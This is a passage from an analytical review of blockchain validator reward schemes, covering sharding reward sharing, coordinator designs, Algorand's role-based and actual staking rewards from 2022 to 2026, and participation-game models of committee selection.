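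A chain can avoid this dilution by paying a fixed amount for each recorded contribution instead of dividing a fixed pot. Zhang calculates the cheapest such reward for a task in which users commit in advance and a random draw then selects who does the work. If all users are equally likely to be selected, paying only for verified contributions is among the cheapest ways to make full participation an equilibrium. It also removes any reason to register without committing to work.

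When users have unequal chances of being selected, paying only those who contribute can cost more than also paying everyone who registers. In one of Zhang's examples, two users have selection chances of one-third and two-thirds, each pays 2 to register and 3 to prepare, and the task needs only one contributor. If the chain pays only for contributions, it has to pay 15 for each one to cover the costs of the user who is selected less often, which overpays the other user. The expected total is 15. If the chain instead pays 8 per contribution, plus 3 to each registered user if the task succeeds, the expected total falls to 12.67.

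### A coordinator that tells members whether to work

To apply the thresholds, a member has to know how many others will cooperate and whether its list matches theirs. Manshaei and colleagues add a coordinator to each shard to supply this information, and call this scheme incentive-compatible reward sharing.

1. Each validator solves its puzzle, joins a committee and receives a list of transactions.
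2. It sends the coordinator a hash of the list, a short fingerprint that is the same only for identical lists. The coordinator can be a randomly chosen member or a trusted outsider.
3. The coordinator finds the largest group of members with the same hash. If the group is smaller than the quorum, it tells everyone to defect.
4. Otherwise, it publishes the group's membership and calculates θ₁ and θ₂, using the group's size as l.
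5. A member of the group defects if its list has θ₁ transactions or fewer. A member outside the group defects if its list has θ₂ or more. All the others check their transactions, vote and sign.
6. At the end of the epoch, the chain divides the reward among those who cooperated. A member of the published group that did not work receives nothing.

Participation-based sharing already pays idle members nothing, so the coordinator adds information without changing the payoffs. Manshaei and colleagues nonetheless describe the last step as a new punishment.

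The algorithm's advice can leave members worse off than if they had stayed idle. Suppose 85 of 100 lists match and there are 10,000 transactions. With l = 85, θ₁ is about 8,290, so the algorithm advises the 85 to work. θ₂ is about 12,314, so it advises the 15 members with other lists to work too. All 100 then work, although the coordinator calculated the thresholds for 85. If the chain pays all 100, each receives 10.33 for work that costs 11. If it pays only the 85, the other 15 work for nothing. The algorithm does not specify which members the chain pays. The simplest fix is to pay only the published group and tell the rest to stay idle, which gives each of the 85 a share of 12.16.

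The coordinator also tells everyone to defect in cases where a smaller group could work at a profit. With 5,000 transactions and a quorum of 51, the group of 85 falls short of θ₁, so nobody works, although the pot could pay 62 members. If the coordinator named only as many members as the pot could pay, chosen by lot, blocks would be possible from 3,660 transactions instead of 8,290. It could also name fewer members than the pot could pay. With 55 named members, each would receive 9.70 for work that costs 8.50, and idle members who joined would not dilute the reward because the chain would not pay them.

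### What the simulations show

Manshaei and colleagues simulated equal sharing, participation-based sharing and the coordinator version. Committees had about 100 members and a quorum of about 51, and about 15% of members had lists that differed from the shard's result. Each plotted point is the average of 100 simulated epochs. The experiments on the block reward and the network size used a higher optional cost, because the cost of checking a transaction was set to 0.001 instead of 0.0005.

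| Quantity varied | Other values | Break-even if 100 members share the pot | Break-even if 85 members share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions per shard, 500 to 15,000 | 3,000 members, block reward of 1,000 | 11,333 transactions | 8,290 transactions |
| Block reward, 1,000 to 7,000 | 1,000 members, 10,000 transactions per shard | reward of 6,000 | reward of 3,600 |
| Network size, 100 to 6,000 members | block reward of 10,000, 10,000 transactions per shard | 1,667 members | 2,778 members |

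Members always defected under equal sharing. Under the other two rules, they defected when traffic or the block reward was low and cooperated once it was high enough. They also switched from cooperating to defecting as the network grew, because more shards divided the same block reward. In the largest networks, the average payoff settled near −10, the cost of a seat. In all three experiments, most members cooperated over a wider range of conditions under the coordinator version than under participation-based sharing alone.

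The break-even points in the table, which come from the payoff formula, suggest why the coordinator helped. With a coordinator, members know that about 85 of them will share the pot. Without one, a cautious member might assume that all 100 will. Manshaei and colleagues do not explain how the simulated members without a coordinator estimated how many would share. If those members assumed 100, the coordinator's advantage came from the 15% of lists that did not match, and it would disappear if every list matched.

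The formula also implies that cooperation could have survived in two of the experiments. At the lowest block reward the pot could pay 68 members, and in the largest network it could pay 72, both above the quorum of 51. The simulated majorities still defected, which is consistent with all members comparing the same threshold and making the same choice. So the simulations mostly test what happens when members act alike on different information. They don't rule out an equilibrium in which some members work and others stay idle.

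### Who keeps the record

Participation-based sharing depends on an accurate list of participants. The coordinator receives the hashes privately, so other members can't check whether it grouped them correctly. A coordinator that is also a member has a reason to cheat, because every name it leaves out raises the shares of the rest. At 10,000 transactions, cutting the record from 93 names to 67 would raise each remaining share from 11.11 to 15.42. Manshaei and colleagues suggest that an outsider could do the job, since the hashes reveal nothing sensitive. But the main worry is an inaccurate list, and an outsider could miscount just as easily.

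Tendermint has the same weakness, but there the next block's proposer chooses which votes to record. A later proposer can include an omitted transaction, but Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi point out that an omitted vote is lost for good, because each block records votes only for the block before it. Tendermint's original design relies on the threat of retaliation, since the victim can leave out the proposer's vote when its own turn comes. This threat fails if the proposer's block carries far larger fees than the victim's. To give late votes time to arrive, Tendermint's software waits one second by default after each block. In a test with 128 validators around the world, this wait made up about one second of the average 2.5 seconds per block.

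*Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas and colleagues, 2024) shows how a single hostile proposer can manipulate Ethereum's payments for timely votes to make the network discard a long run of blocks. The paper also proposes a different reward mechanism that restores the voters' role as a check on the proposer.

### False hashes

Members send their hashes before they check anything, so a matching hash shows at most that a member has the same list as the others, and the member could have copied it from a neighbour. An adversary could do more damage by sending false hashes. If 85 lists would have matched and the quorum is 67, 19 false hashes reduce the matching group to 66, and the coordinator tells everyone to defect. The voting protocol alone tolerates 33 hostile members out of 100, so the coordinator makes the shard easier to stop in this case.

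The 19 could also send correct hashes and then stay silent. The coordinator would name 85 members, but only 66 would vote, and each of those 66 would have spent 11 for nothing. Manshaei and colleagues acknowledge that hostile members might send false hashes or ignore instructions, but leave such members out of their model.

Instead of recruiting 19 accomplices, an adversary may be able to hold 19 seats itself by posing as 19 participants, which is usually called a *Sybil attack*. *On the Feasibility of Sybil Attacks in Shard-Based Permissionless Blockchains* shows that a single participant with enough computing power can solve enough of Elastico's puzzles to compromise the protocol.

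### One failed shard

A cooperator in a successful shard loses its reward if any other shard misses its quorum. Members who anticipate this will value the pot at less than its face value. If each shard succeeds with a probability of 99%, all 30 succeed in only 74% of epochs. At 10,000 transactions, the expected pot is then 764, enough to pay 69 members. If each shard succeeds 98% of the time, the expected pot pays only 51 members, fewer than the quorum of 67. If shards shared the progress of their votes, as Manshaei and colleagues propose, members could avoid working on a block that will fail.

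A designer could instead drop the all-or-nothing rule and let the chain add the shards that succeeded. Under equal sharing, this would remove most of the incentive to complete a quorum. Under participation-based sharing, a member that stops taking part loses its share of its own shard's reward, whatever the other shards do. The chain can therefore keep running when a shard fails without weakening members' incentive to take part.

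### How far the numbers carry over

The number of cooperators depends heavily on the ratio between the fee for a transaction and the cost of checking it. In the worked example this ratio is 0.1/0.0005 = 200, so as traffic grows, the number of members the pot can pay approaches 200 but never reaches it. A committee of 100 is well below that limit. But with these values, an Elastico committee of 600 could never reach its 301 signatures, or the 400 votes it needs for agreement, no matter how many transactions it handled. To pay 400 members from fees, the fee would have to be at least about 0.2 per transaction.

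The values are illustrative, so the calculation does not show that Elastico would fail. A designer can repeat it with measured costs. The security analysis gives a minimum committee size, and the ratio of fee to checking cost gives a rough maximum number of members that fees can support. If that maximum is below the quorum, the chain needs a larger block reward or higher fees, and more traffic won't help.

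Participation-based sharing also pays members who sign without checking. At 10,000 transactions, skipping the checks raises a cooperator's gain from 0.11 to 5.11. Motepalli and Jacobsen (2021), in *Reward Mechanism for Blockchains Using Evolutionary Game Theory*, studied a single committee with a similar rule, under which only members who vote with the winning side share the reward. They found that a reward-maximising member's best response is to sign every block, valid or not.

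Motepalli and Jacobsen also simulated how strategies spread over many blocks, with a voting cost of 1, a voting reward of 10, and a gain of 100 from a successful attack. With participation-based pay alone, honest voting persisted when 10% of validators started out malicious, but largely disappeared within 75 rounds when a third did. Adding a penalty of 100 for voting against the majority kept honest voting stable when a third started out malicious as well. However, the rule treats the majority's view as correct, so it would penalize honest validators if a malicious group reached a quorum.

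### Replacing mining with proof of identity

Cerezo Sánchez (2020), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-of-Identity*, adapts the sharding game to a chain whose validators get their seats by proving that they hold a valid national identity card or electronic passport, rather than by mining. They use a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Requiring an identity document limits how many validators one person can run, which makes it harder to flood a committee with false hashes. A corrupt government could still issue fake documents, so Cerezo Sánchez proposes removing any country that does so from the list of accepted issuers.

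In this version, the mandatory cost disappears and defectors pay a penalty p. A cooperator has no reason to stop as long as pot/l − c_o is at least −p, so the number of cooperators becomes pot/(c_o − p). At 5,000 transactions, a penalty of 2 raises that number from 62 to 82, enough for a two-thirds quorum. The published formulas contain sign errors. In the minimum number of transactions, the theorem adds p where its proof correctly subtracts it. In the maximum for members with other lists, the theorem and its proof both subtract p where the payoffs require adding it. The published maximum therefore wrongly implies that a larger penalty makes these members less willing to work.

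The penalty also applies only to validators who join the committee. With 82 cooperators, each receives 6.50 for work that costs 8.50 and loses 2, about the same as a defector. Validators whose seats cost nothing would do better to stay off the committee and earn 0. If they can leave before the epoch starts, the number willing to serve falls back to 62, the most whose costs the pot can cover. Free seats do help with enrolment, because members who only break even on their work no longer lose the price of a seat.

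Cerezo Sánchez objects that the coordinator adds messages and delay and gives hostile members a chance to lie, and proposes signed receipts instead. Each validator that receives a transaction returns a receipt to the sender, who passes it to the members who lead and verify the vote. Anyone who signed for transactions but did not take part in the vote receives no reward. The other members divide that share, so they have a reason to hand over the receipts, and a random sample of receipts per member is enough to catch most defectors. The receipts stop a member from denying that it received the transactions, but they don't show that it checked them, and whoever collects the votes can still leave out a member that did.

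## Dividing the reward by role and stake: the Algorand case

Participation-based sharing gives every recorded member the same amount, which suits a shard whose members all do the same work. On Algorand, a proof-of-stake chain, validators do different jobs in each round, at different costs. In *On Incentive Compatible Role-based Reward Distribution in Algorand*, Fooladgar, Manshaei and colleagues (2019) examined an early plan by the Algorand Foundation, which supports the chain, to pay everyone by stake alone. They concluded that the plan could not keep validators working, and proposed role-based sharing, which sets aside a separate part of the reward for each job. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the 2018 sharding analysis.

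### Three jobs and a private lottery

Algorand adds one block per round. At the start of a round, each validator's computer combines its private key with a public random seed to produce a number that nobody else could have predicted and a proof that the number is genuine. The validator wins a job if the number meets a condition, which is set so that the chance of winning is proportional to the validator's stake. Nobody else knows who has won until the winner publishes its proof along with a block or a vote.

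One draw selects the proposers, which the paper calls leaders. A round can have up to 70 of them, and each assembles and broadcasts a block. The other validators keep the valid block whose proof has the highest priority. Further draws select a new committee for each step of voting. Two steps narrow the choice to a single block, or to an empty one if no block gets enough votes. When messages travel quickly, one more step is usually enough to reach agreement, and a much larger final committee confirms the result.

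Everyone else online is an ordinary validator. Ordinary validators don't propose or vote, but like proposers and committee members, they check transactions, forward messages and count votes. Fooladgar and colleagues assume that one round costs a proposer 16 micro-Algos (millionths of an Algo, the chain's currency), a committee member 12 and an ordinary validator 6.

A defector in this model stays online and runs only the lottery, which costs 5. The mandatory cost is therefore 5, and the optional costs are 11 for a proposer, 7 for a committee member and 1 for an ordinary validator.

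### The plan to pay by stake alone

The Foundation intended to distribute up to 1.75 billion Algos, starting with 10 million over the first 500,000 blocks, or 20 per round. By the twelfth period of 500,000 blocks, the figure would have reached 76 per round. Transaction fees would go into a separate pool for later use. If the reward for a round is B and all stakes add up to S_N, a validator with stake s would receive

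B · s / S_N

whatever its job, and whether or not it did that job.

Suppose the validators hold a total of 50 million Algos and B is 20. A validator with 100 Algos receives 40 micro-Algos. If enough others are working to produce the block, the validator faces this choice, in micro-Algos.

| Job this round | Payoff from working | Payoff from running only the lottery | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
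| Proposer | 24 | 35 | 11 |
| Committee member | 28 | 35 | 7 |
| Ordinary validator | 34 | 35 | 1 |

The last column contains only costs, so a larger reward would not change it. Universal cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium for any value of B if there is more than one proposer. Universal defection is an equilibrium, as it was in the sharding game. In the model, going offline is worse than defecting because a validator that stays online but does no work still collects its share.

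Fooladgar and colleagues' two theorems cover only the cases in which everyone works or nobody does, so they do not prove the paper's conclusion that rational validators would all defect. An equilibrium in which exactly enough committee members vote may still exist under stake-only pay, with the same difficulties as under equal sharing.

### What happens when some validators stop

To test how much defection the network could tolerate, Fooladgar and colleagues simulated Algorand's protocol 100 times at each of six levels, from 5% to 30% of validators defecting. They picked the defectors at random, gave validators stakes spread evenly between 1 and 50 Algos, and had each validator send its messages to five others. For every round, they recorded the percentage of validators that received enough votes to identify a final block, a tentative block, or neither. A final block rules out any rival for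 that round, but a tentative one doesn't yet. The plotted values are averages that leave out the top and bottom 20% of results.

With 5% defecting, about 7% of validators received no block and the number of tentative blocks rose. With 15% defecting, the network recovered from many tentative blocks in round 17 to mostly final ones in round 18, but after round 30 most validators no longer reached a final block. With 30% defecting, the network failed within the first few rounds.

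The failure at 15% is surprising because Algorand's design assumes only that honest validators hold more than two-thirds of the stake. Fooladgar and colleagues attribute it to a loss of timely communication, because defectors stop both voting and forwarding messages. They add that the random draw may sometimes have put more than a third of the stake among the defectors, but that is unlikely to matter much at 15% unless the simulated network was very small. The lowest defection level they tested was 5%, so it is unclear how many validators would have missed blocks without defection. The simulation also imposes defection instead of deriving it from payoffs, so it measures only the damage defectors would do. The argument that validators would defect comes from the game.

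### Splitting the reward three ways

Role-based sharing divides B into a share α for proposers, a share β for committee members and a share γ for ordinary validators, with α + β + γ = 1. Within each group, members split their part in proportion to stake. If the proposers' stakes add up to S_L and the ordinary validators' stakes to S_K, a proposer with stake s compares

working: αB · s/S_L − c_L

defecting: γB · s/(S_K + s) − c_so

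where c_L is the proposer's full cost and c_so is the cost of the lottery. The second line reflects the private lottery. A proposer that stays silent never shows its proof, so to the rest of the network it looks like an ordinary validator, and it collects an ordinary validator's pay. This is a neat feature of the scheme, because no one has to identify the proposers that shirked.

Rearranging the comparison gives the smallest reward that keeps proposers working. The same steps give the bound for committee members, whose full cost is c_M and whose stakes add up to S_M. For ordinary validators, whose full cost is c_K, the paper assumes that defecting would stop the block and bring in nothing. The three bounds are

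B > (c_L − c_so) / (s_L · (α/S_L − γ/(S_K + s_L)))

B > (c_M − c_so) / (s_M · (β/S_M − γ/(S_K + s_M)))

B > (c_K − c_so) · S_K / (γ · s_K)

where s_L, s_M and s_K are the smallest stakes in each group. The smallest holders matter because a job costs the same whatever the stake, while the pay shrinks with it. The expressions in the inner brackets must also be positive, which means that an Algo of stake has to earn more in a proposer's or a committee member's hands than in an ordinary validator's.

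Fooladgar and colleagues work this out for 500,000 validators holding 50 million Algos, with shares of 2%, 3% and 95%.

| Group | Total stake | Smallest stake | Optional cost (micro-Algos) | Smallest sufficient reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers | 26 | 1 | 11 | 0.014 Algos |
| Committee members | 13,000 | 1 | 7 | 3.1 Algos |
| Ordinary validators | 49,986,974 | 10 | 1 | 5.3 Algos |

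To satisfy all three bounds, the reward must be about 5.3 Algos per round (the paper gives 5.2). Most of that comes from the bound for ordinary validators, the group with the least to do. Each of them could save only 1 micro-Algo by defecting, but the validator with 10 Algos has to receive at least that much, which sets the rate at 0.1 micro-Algos per Algo of stake. The chain then pays that rate on nearly 50 million Algos. All the optional work in a round costs at most about 0.6 Algos, so roughly nine-tenths of the reward is paid on top of validators' costs.

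The shares in the example require a slightly larger reward than necessary. The proposers need a pool of 0.0003 Algos, the committee needs 0.09, and the ordinary validators need 5.0. A reward of 5.1 Algos would be enough if about 98% of it went to the ordinary validators.

### Compared with 20 Algos per round

Fooladgar and colleagues present the result as a large saving. The Foundation's schedule would have paid out 310 million Algos over the first six million blocks, while paying 5.2 Algos per round would have totaled about 31 million.

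Little of that saving comes from dividing the reward by role. If each ordinary validator can stop the block, stake-only pay would also keep them working for about 5 Algos per round, so the planned 20 was more than this group needed. Dividing the reward by role does give small holders enough pay when they are selected for a job. At 5.3 Algos per round, a committee member with 1 Algo would get about 0.1 micro-Algos under stake-only pay and about 12 under role-based sharing, for work that costs 7.

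The 5.3 figure also depends on the smallest stake the chain commits to pay for. The bound for ordinary validators is close to the optional cost times the total stake, divided by the smallest stake. Lowering the smallest stake from 10 Algos to 1 therefore raises the bill from about 5 to about 50. The simulations gave about 50 for stakes spread evenly between 1 and 200 Algos, and about 1.2 when validators held about 2,000 Algos each, with more than a billion in total.

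A designer can avoid most of this cost by not paying the smallest holders. In the network with stakes from 1 to 200, about 3% of validators hold 7 Algos or less, and together they hold about 0.1% of the stake. Without them, the formula requires about 7 Algos in rewards instead of 50. Fooladgar and colleagues tried cut-offs of 3, 5 and 7 Algos and concluded that the network would still communicate well enough. But unpaid validators have no reason to forward messages, and in the paper's simulation, defection by 5% of validators was enough to do visible damage.

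### Can one ordinary validator stop the block?

The largest of the three bounds holds only if an ordinary validator loses its reward by defecting. The paper's Theorem 3 derives this from strong synchrony, a state of the network in which most honest validators, for example 95%, can get a message to most of the others within a set time. According to the theorem, for any set of validators that together form such a network, it is an equilibrium for all proposers, all committee members and all ordinary validators in the set to work while everyone else is idle. According to the proof, the round would produce no final block if a single member of the set defected.

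The definition does not support the claim that each member is pivotal. In a network of 500,000 validators, 95% is 475,000. If 490,000 are working and one stops, the network is still strongly synchronous and the validator that stopped still gets paid. Each member could be pivotal only if the set had exactly as many validators as it needed, and even then the 95% is an example, not a threshold below which communication breaks down. The proof that stake-only pay fails relies on the opposite assumption, that the remaining validators still produce the block when one ordinary validator defects.

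Once an ordinary validator is no longer pivotal, it earns the same share whether it works or not and saves 1 micro-Algo by defecting, so no reward is large enough to make it work. If its defection has probability P of making the network lose the block, the minimum reward becomes 5.3/P Algos per round. A one-in-a-thousand chance would require about 5,300 Algos. The planned reward of 20 Algos would be enough only if P were above 26%.

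This objection does not affect the bounds for proposers and committee members, because both lose the larger payment for their role if they stay silent. Meeting only these two bounds would take about 0.09 Algos per round. The paper's algorithm uses only them to search for the cheapest reward shares, although the text relies on the third bound. As written, the algorithm would leave almost nothing for ordinary validators. Like the sharding game, the Algorand game leaves out members who vote without checking.

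The pay for ordinary validators is also too low for small holders. With a reward of 5.3 Algos per round, the validator with 10 Algos receives 1 micro-Algo and spends 6, so it loses 5 in every round. As in the sharding game, a validator that expects such a loss will not enrol. Covering the full 6 would take a reward of about 32 Algos, which is more than the Foundation first planned to pay. Role-based sharing can therefore give selected members a reason to work for a small reward, but keeping small holders online so that the lottery can select them costs much more.

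### Algorand's payments from 2022 to 2026

The Foundation did not adopt the role-based rule. Its early scheme, participation rewards, was looser than the one in the game because it paid anyone who held Algos in an account, without requiring them to do anything else. In *Blockchain Participation Games*, Chaidos, Kiayias and Markakis (2023) cite it as a real example of a chain that pays people who may not be doing the work. They attribute such schemes to the burden of record-keeping, since a chain must record every contributor to pay exactly those who contributed.

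The payments fell to zero in April 2022, according to the Algorand Foundation's *Algorand Staking Rewards*, and governance rewards replaced them. These went to people who took part in the network's governance, which is also separate from running a validator. In *Governance rewards it's a wrap*, Belotti (2025) announced that the programme was ending after three and a half years. For nearly three years, then, nobody was paid for proposing, voting or forwarding.

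The blockchain kept working throughout, which a model of purely reward-maximising validators does not predict. Algorand's *Staking Rewards*, a chapter of the protocol's specification, explains that the designers expected large holders to run validators because doing so was cheap and would protect the value of their Algos. Fewer did so than the designers wanted. The hardware was a minor expense, but keeping a machine monitored and ready to restart at all hours was not.

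Algorand began paying for work in January 2025, and the whole reward goes to the proposer of the accepted block. Algorand Foundation's *Algorand rolls out crypto's most inclusive staking rewards program* (2025) gives the reward as 10 Algos per block, falling by 1% every million blocks, plus half of the block's transaction fees. To qualify, an account must pay 2 Algos to opt in and hold between 30,000 and 70 million Algos. The community voted for the lower limit, which the Foundation says is meant to avoid a flood of tiny validators that could slow the network. The limit also avoids the cost that small stakes added in the 2019 calculation. Smaller holders can still take part, but they earn rewards only through pools or other delegation services. The upper limit is meant to keep the network from depending on one huge account, although a large holder could presumably divide its stake among several.

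In January 2026, validators had 2.0 billion Algos online, according to the Algorand Foundation's *January 2026 Algo Insights Report* (2026), and the bonus had decayed to about 9 Algos per block. At roughly 2.8 seconds per block, the smallest eligible account, with 30,000 Algos, would propose a block about once every two days and earn about 124 Algos a month from the bonus. The Foundation estimates that renting a suitable machine costs 15 to 20 dollars a month, so this account breaks even when an Algo is worth about 12 to 16 US cents, before counting the owner's time.

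The published totals fit the rule. At 9 Algos per block, rewards for that month's roughly 957,000 blocks would have totaled 8.6 million Algos, and validators received 6.87 million, or 80% of that. This is close to the community's 80.4% share of the online stake. The Algorand Foundation held the rest and forgoes its own rewards. Its *Transparency report* (2026) lists 20 million Algos in staking rewards for the first quarter of 2026.

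### Checks on whether a validator is present

Paying validators also gives people a reason to enrol and then run their machines carelessly. Stake registered as online counts towards the total from which the chain calculates its quorum even when its validator doesn't vote, which makes it harder to agree on blocks. The 2025 rules therefore include two tests of whether a validator is active.

Algorand treats an account as absent if it has not proposed a block for 20 times the interval expected from its stake. A working validator has about a 2 in a billion chance of going that long without proposing by bad luck. An account with 2% of the online stake should propose once every 50 rounds, so its limit is 1,000 rounds, or about 47 minutes. (The specification's example gives 500 rounds, which does not match its formula.) An account with 30,000 Algos would have to go about six weeks without proposing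 to be treated as absent.

For small accounts, the chain uses random challenges instead. Every 1,000 rounds it selects one account in 32, and each selected account has 200 rounds to respond with a signed message called a heartbeat. An account that fails either test goes offline and loses its eligibility, and its owner must pay the 2-Algo fee again to regain it.

The designers had in mind a validator whose owner switches it off overnight. If it is off for eight hours, it will miss a challenge about one night in four, so the fees average about half an Algo a day. The account would still earn about 2.8 Algos a day from the hours it is on, so the fee alone does not make the habit unprofitable. But the owner also has to notice the suspension and bring the account back online, and earns nothing until then. This probably deters more people than the fee does.

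Neither test measures voting, so a validator that proposed whenever it won the draw and answered every challenge would keep its full reward even if it never voted. In the terms of the 2019 model, Algorand has set α at 100% and β and γ at zero, so the committee bound cannot hold at any reward. Committee members vote anyway, probably because a validator has to run nearly all of the same software to propose a block, and skipping votes would mean altering that software to save very little. The payment to proposers thus covers the cost of keeping a machine running, and a running machine votes by default. This discourages neglect. As Algorand acknowledges, it does little to stop a deliberate attempt to put silent stake online, because heartbeats are easy to fake and the rule relies on there being no profit in faking them.

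Paying only the proposer simplifies bookkeeping because each block already contains its proposer's address. Paying committee members would require a reliable list of thousands of voters per round.

Participation rose after the change. The Algorand Foundation reported in December 2025 that online stake had grown from about 1 billion to 2 billion Algos in just over a year, and that the number of validators had risen by 121% to nearly 2,000. Rewards are the most likely cause, although governance rewards also ended in the same period, leaving holders with fewer other ways to earn.

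### Who pays once the bonus ends

The bonus comes from the Foundation's treasury, and the specification describes it as intentionally unsustainable from fees. By November 2026 it should have decayed to about 8.2 Algos per block. At the minimum fee of 0.001 Algos, every block would need about 16,400 transactions for the proposer's half of the fees to match that. The chain had averaged about 60 transactions per block by March 2026, based on 3.51 billion transactions and roughly 60 million blocks. The block count is estimated from the planned upgrade at round 66,684,510 reported in EconoTimes' *Algorand Schedules Nov. 5 Consensus Transition With algod v5.0.5* (2026).

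In November 2026 the Foundation confirmed that staking rewards would continue until January 2028, according to a Taiwanese news report, 品傳媒's *Algorand基金會暫停xGov計畫 不再研議解除ALGO供給上限、質押獎勵保留* (2026). It also shelved three ideas for raising money to pay validators in the longer run: issuing Algos beyond the cap of 10 billion, raising the minimum fee, and capturing the profit from choosing the order of transactions. The Foundation says it is looking for a sustainable source of revenue but has not named one.

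## Setting the reward when committee members are drawn at random

Algorand picks its committees by lottery, so a validator has to keep a machine running before it knows whether it has been selected. The reward therefore has to cover the rounds in which the validator stands by and earns nothing. Chaidos and colleagues worked out how large the reward must be in a family of models they call participation games. Zhang extended the analysis to validators that must set aside computing or network capacity before the lottery.

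### The participation game

Each of n validators decides once, simultaneously with the others, whether to take part in a round. Taking part costs c_m, mostly for running the software. The chain then selects each participant independently with probability q. In the basic version, a selected participant always does the task. The round succeeds if at least k selected participants do the task, where k is now the quorum, not the number of shards. If the round succeeds, each selected participant receives a reward r, and every validator, including those that stayed out, gets v, the value it places on the chain working.

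A validator's choice depends on two probabilities:

S = the chance that at least k − 1 of the other participants are selected

D = the chance that exactly k − 1 of them are selected

S is the chance that the round succeeds if the validator is selected and works. D is the chance that it is pivotal. If the validator stays out, the others have to reach the quorum by themselves, which happens with probability S − D, so it expects v · (S − D). If it takes part, it expects

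(1 − q) · v · (S − D) + q · (r + v) · S − c_m

Subtracting the first payoff from the second gives the condition for taking part:

q · (r · S + v · D) ≥ c_m

If this holds when the other n − 1 validators all take part, full participation is an equilibrium.

One of the paper's examples has 60 validators, a selection probability of 0.3 and a quorum of 13. The draw selects 18 validators on average. Suppose taking part costs 1 and v is zero. If everyone takes part, S is 96.5%, so the reward must be at least 1/(0.3 × 0.965) = 3.45. The committee reaches its quorum in 94% of rounds, and at that minimum reward the chain pays out 60 per round on average, which exactly covers the validators' costs.

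Under equal sharing, the reward had to be large because a member gained from working only when its work decided the outcome. Here, a validator earns the reward by taking part, so it has a reason to join even when its contribution almost never decides the outcome.

### Everyone or nobody

When v is zero, the condition reduces to q · r · S ≥ c_m. Suppose only some validators take part. Each participant relies on the other participants to complete the quorum, but an outsider that joined would rely on all the current participants, so its S would be higher. If taking part pays for the participant, joining would pay even better for the outsider. A mixture therefore cannot be an equilibrium, and Chaidos and colleagues prove that the only possible equilibria are full participation and, for a quorum above one, no participation.

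Each extra participant makes the reward more reliable for the others, whereas in the equal-sharing game an extra worker made the others' work unnecessary. The danger is that too few validators expect the others to take part. With a reward of 5, a validator in the 60-member example gains by joining only if it expects at least 43 others to take part. A reward of 10 lowers that number to 35, but a validator that expects to be alone has no reason to join for any reward paid only on success.

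Chaidos and colleagues suggest choosing q between 2k/n and 3k/n, so that full participation would select two to three times as many members as the quorum requires. Nearly half of the validators could then stay out permanently, and the others would still have reason to join. This range suits a task that only needs enough contributions, such as producing a proof for new users. It is unsafe for a committee that votes between rival blocks, because two separate groups of members could each reach the quorum. A quorum of two-thirds of the expected committee gives a lower q, about 1.5k/n.

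### When validators value a working chain

A positive v adds the term q · v · D, the value of possibly being the member that completes the quorum. This term shrinks once there are many participants, so one more participant can now make joining less attractive to the next.

Suppose ten validators each have a one-half chance of selection, the quorum is two, and r and v are both 4.

| Other validators taking part | Expected reward from joining | Expected value of being pivotal | Total |
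|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 0.50 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 2.03 |

If taking part costs 2.4, there is an equilibrium with four participants, because each gains 2.50 before costs by staying, while a fifth would gain only 2.38 by joining. The four participants end up with 2.10 each and the six free-riders with 2.75. Full participation is not an equilibrium at this reward, but raising the reward to 4.8 makes it one and eliminates the four-participant equilibrium.

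Zhang's formula for the smallest number of contributors that can coexist with validators who stay out is, in this game,

(k − 1) + (k − 1) · ((1 − q)/q) · (1 + r/v)

As v falls towards zero, this number grows without limit, which gives the everyone-or-nobody result again. The number also grows with the quorum, so a pool can be too small for coexistence. In the 60-validator example, where the quorum is 13, at least 68 validators would have to contribute if v were as large as the reward.

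A designer should hesitate to count on v, because in a large pool a validator's participation almost never decides the outcome, so even a strong interest in the chain gives it little extra reason to join. v may also depend on who takes part. In the model of Ferraioli and colleagues, a very large holder can sometimes raise the value of its currency by staying out, because the participating stake is then more widely spread.

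### Unequal chances of selection

On a proof-of-stake chain, validators with more stake usually have a better chance of selection. Chaidos and colleagues illustrate the effect with four validators. The two large ones have a one-half chance, and the other two have a one-quarter chance. Taking part costs 1, the reward is 5, the quorum is two and v is zero. The game has three equilibria.

| | Nobody takes part | Only the large validators | All four |
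|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the round succeeds | 0% | 25% | 48% |
| Payoff of each large validator | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Payoff of each small validator | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the middle equilibrium, a large validator earns the reward when the draw selects both large validators, which happens a quarter of the time. Its expected reward is 1.25 and its cost is 1. A small validator that joined would earn the reward only if the draw selected it and at least one large validator, which has a probability of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. Its expected reward would be 0.94, so it would lose 0.06 on average. If the other small validator also took part, the probability would rise to 13/64 and the expected reward to 1.02, so joining would be slightly profitable.

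Validators who are selected more often contribute because the cost of taking part is the same for everyone, while the expected reward grows with the chance of selection. When v is zero, every equilibrium with any participation therefore has a cut-off selection probability, and only validators at or above it take part. At least k validators must take part in such an equilibrium.

Not every cut-off gives an equilibrium. If the large validators' chance falls to one-third and the reward rises to 8, the two large validators can no longer sustain the committee alone, because each would expect a reward of only 8/9, which is less than the cost of 1. It is still an equilibrium for all four to take part. So a designer cannot assume that the large validators will keep the chain going if the small ones leave.

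In the original example, a reward above 5.33 would make a small validator join even if the other small validator stayed out, leaving only the equilibria where everyone joins or nobody does. Raising the reward by about 7% removes the equilibrium in which two validators control the committee. But the large validators, who are already well paid, would also receive the increase.

### Certificates that do not list the voters

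All of this assumes that the chain records which selected members did the task. That record becomes large and slow to check when thousands of validators might vote. A block would have to carry many signatures, along with evidence that each signer had won the draw, and every computer that joined the network later would have to check them.

Cryptographers have found ways to shorten the evidence that enough members signed. *Compact Certificates of Collective Knowledge* (Micali, Reyzin and colleagues, 2020) describes how to compress many signatures into a certificate that convinces a verifier that signers with enough total weight signed, without showing the verifier most of the signatures. These certificates are 50 to 280 times smaller than a simple baseline and take 300 to 4,000 times less computation to check. IOG, the company behind the Cardano blockchain, uses a similar method in Mithril,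 a system for certifying copies of the chain's data. According to IOG's *How Mithril facilitates strong security settings*, an aggregator collects signatures from validators who won a lottery and keeps only k of them. A validator whose signature is dropped did the same work as the others but does not appear in the certificate.

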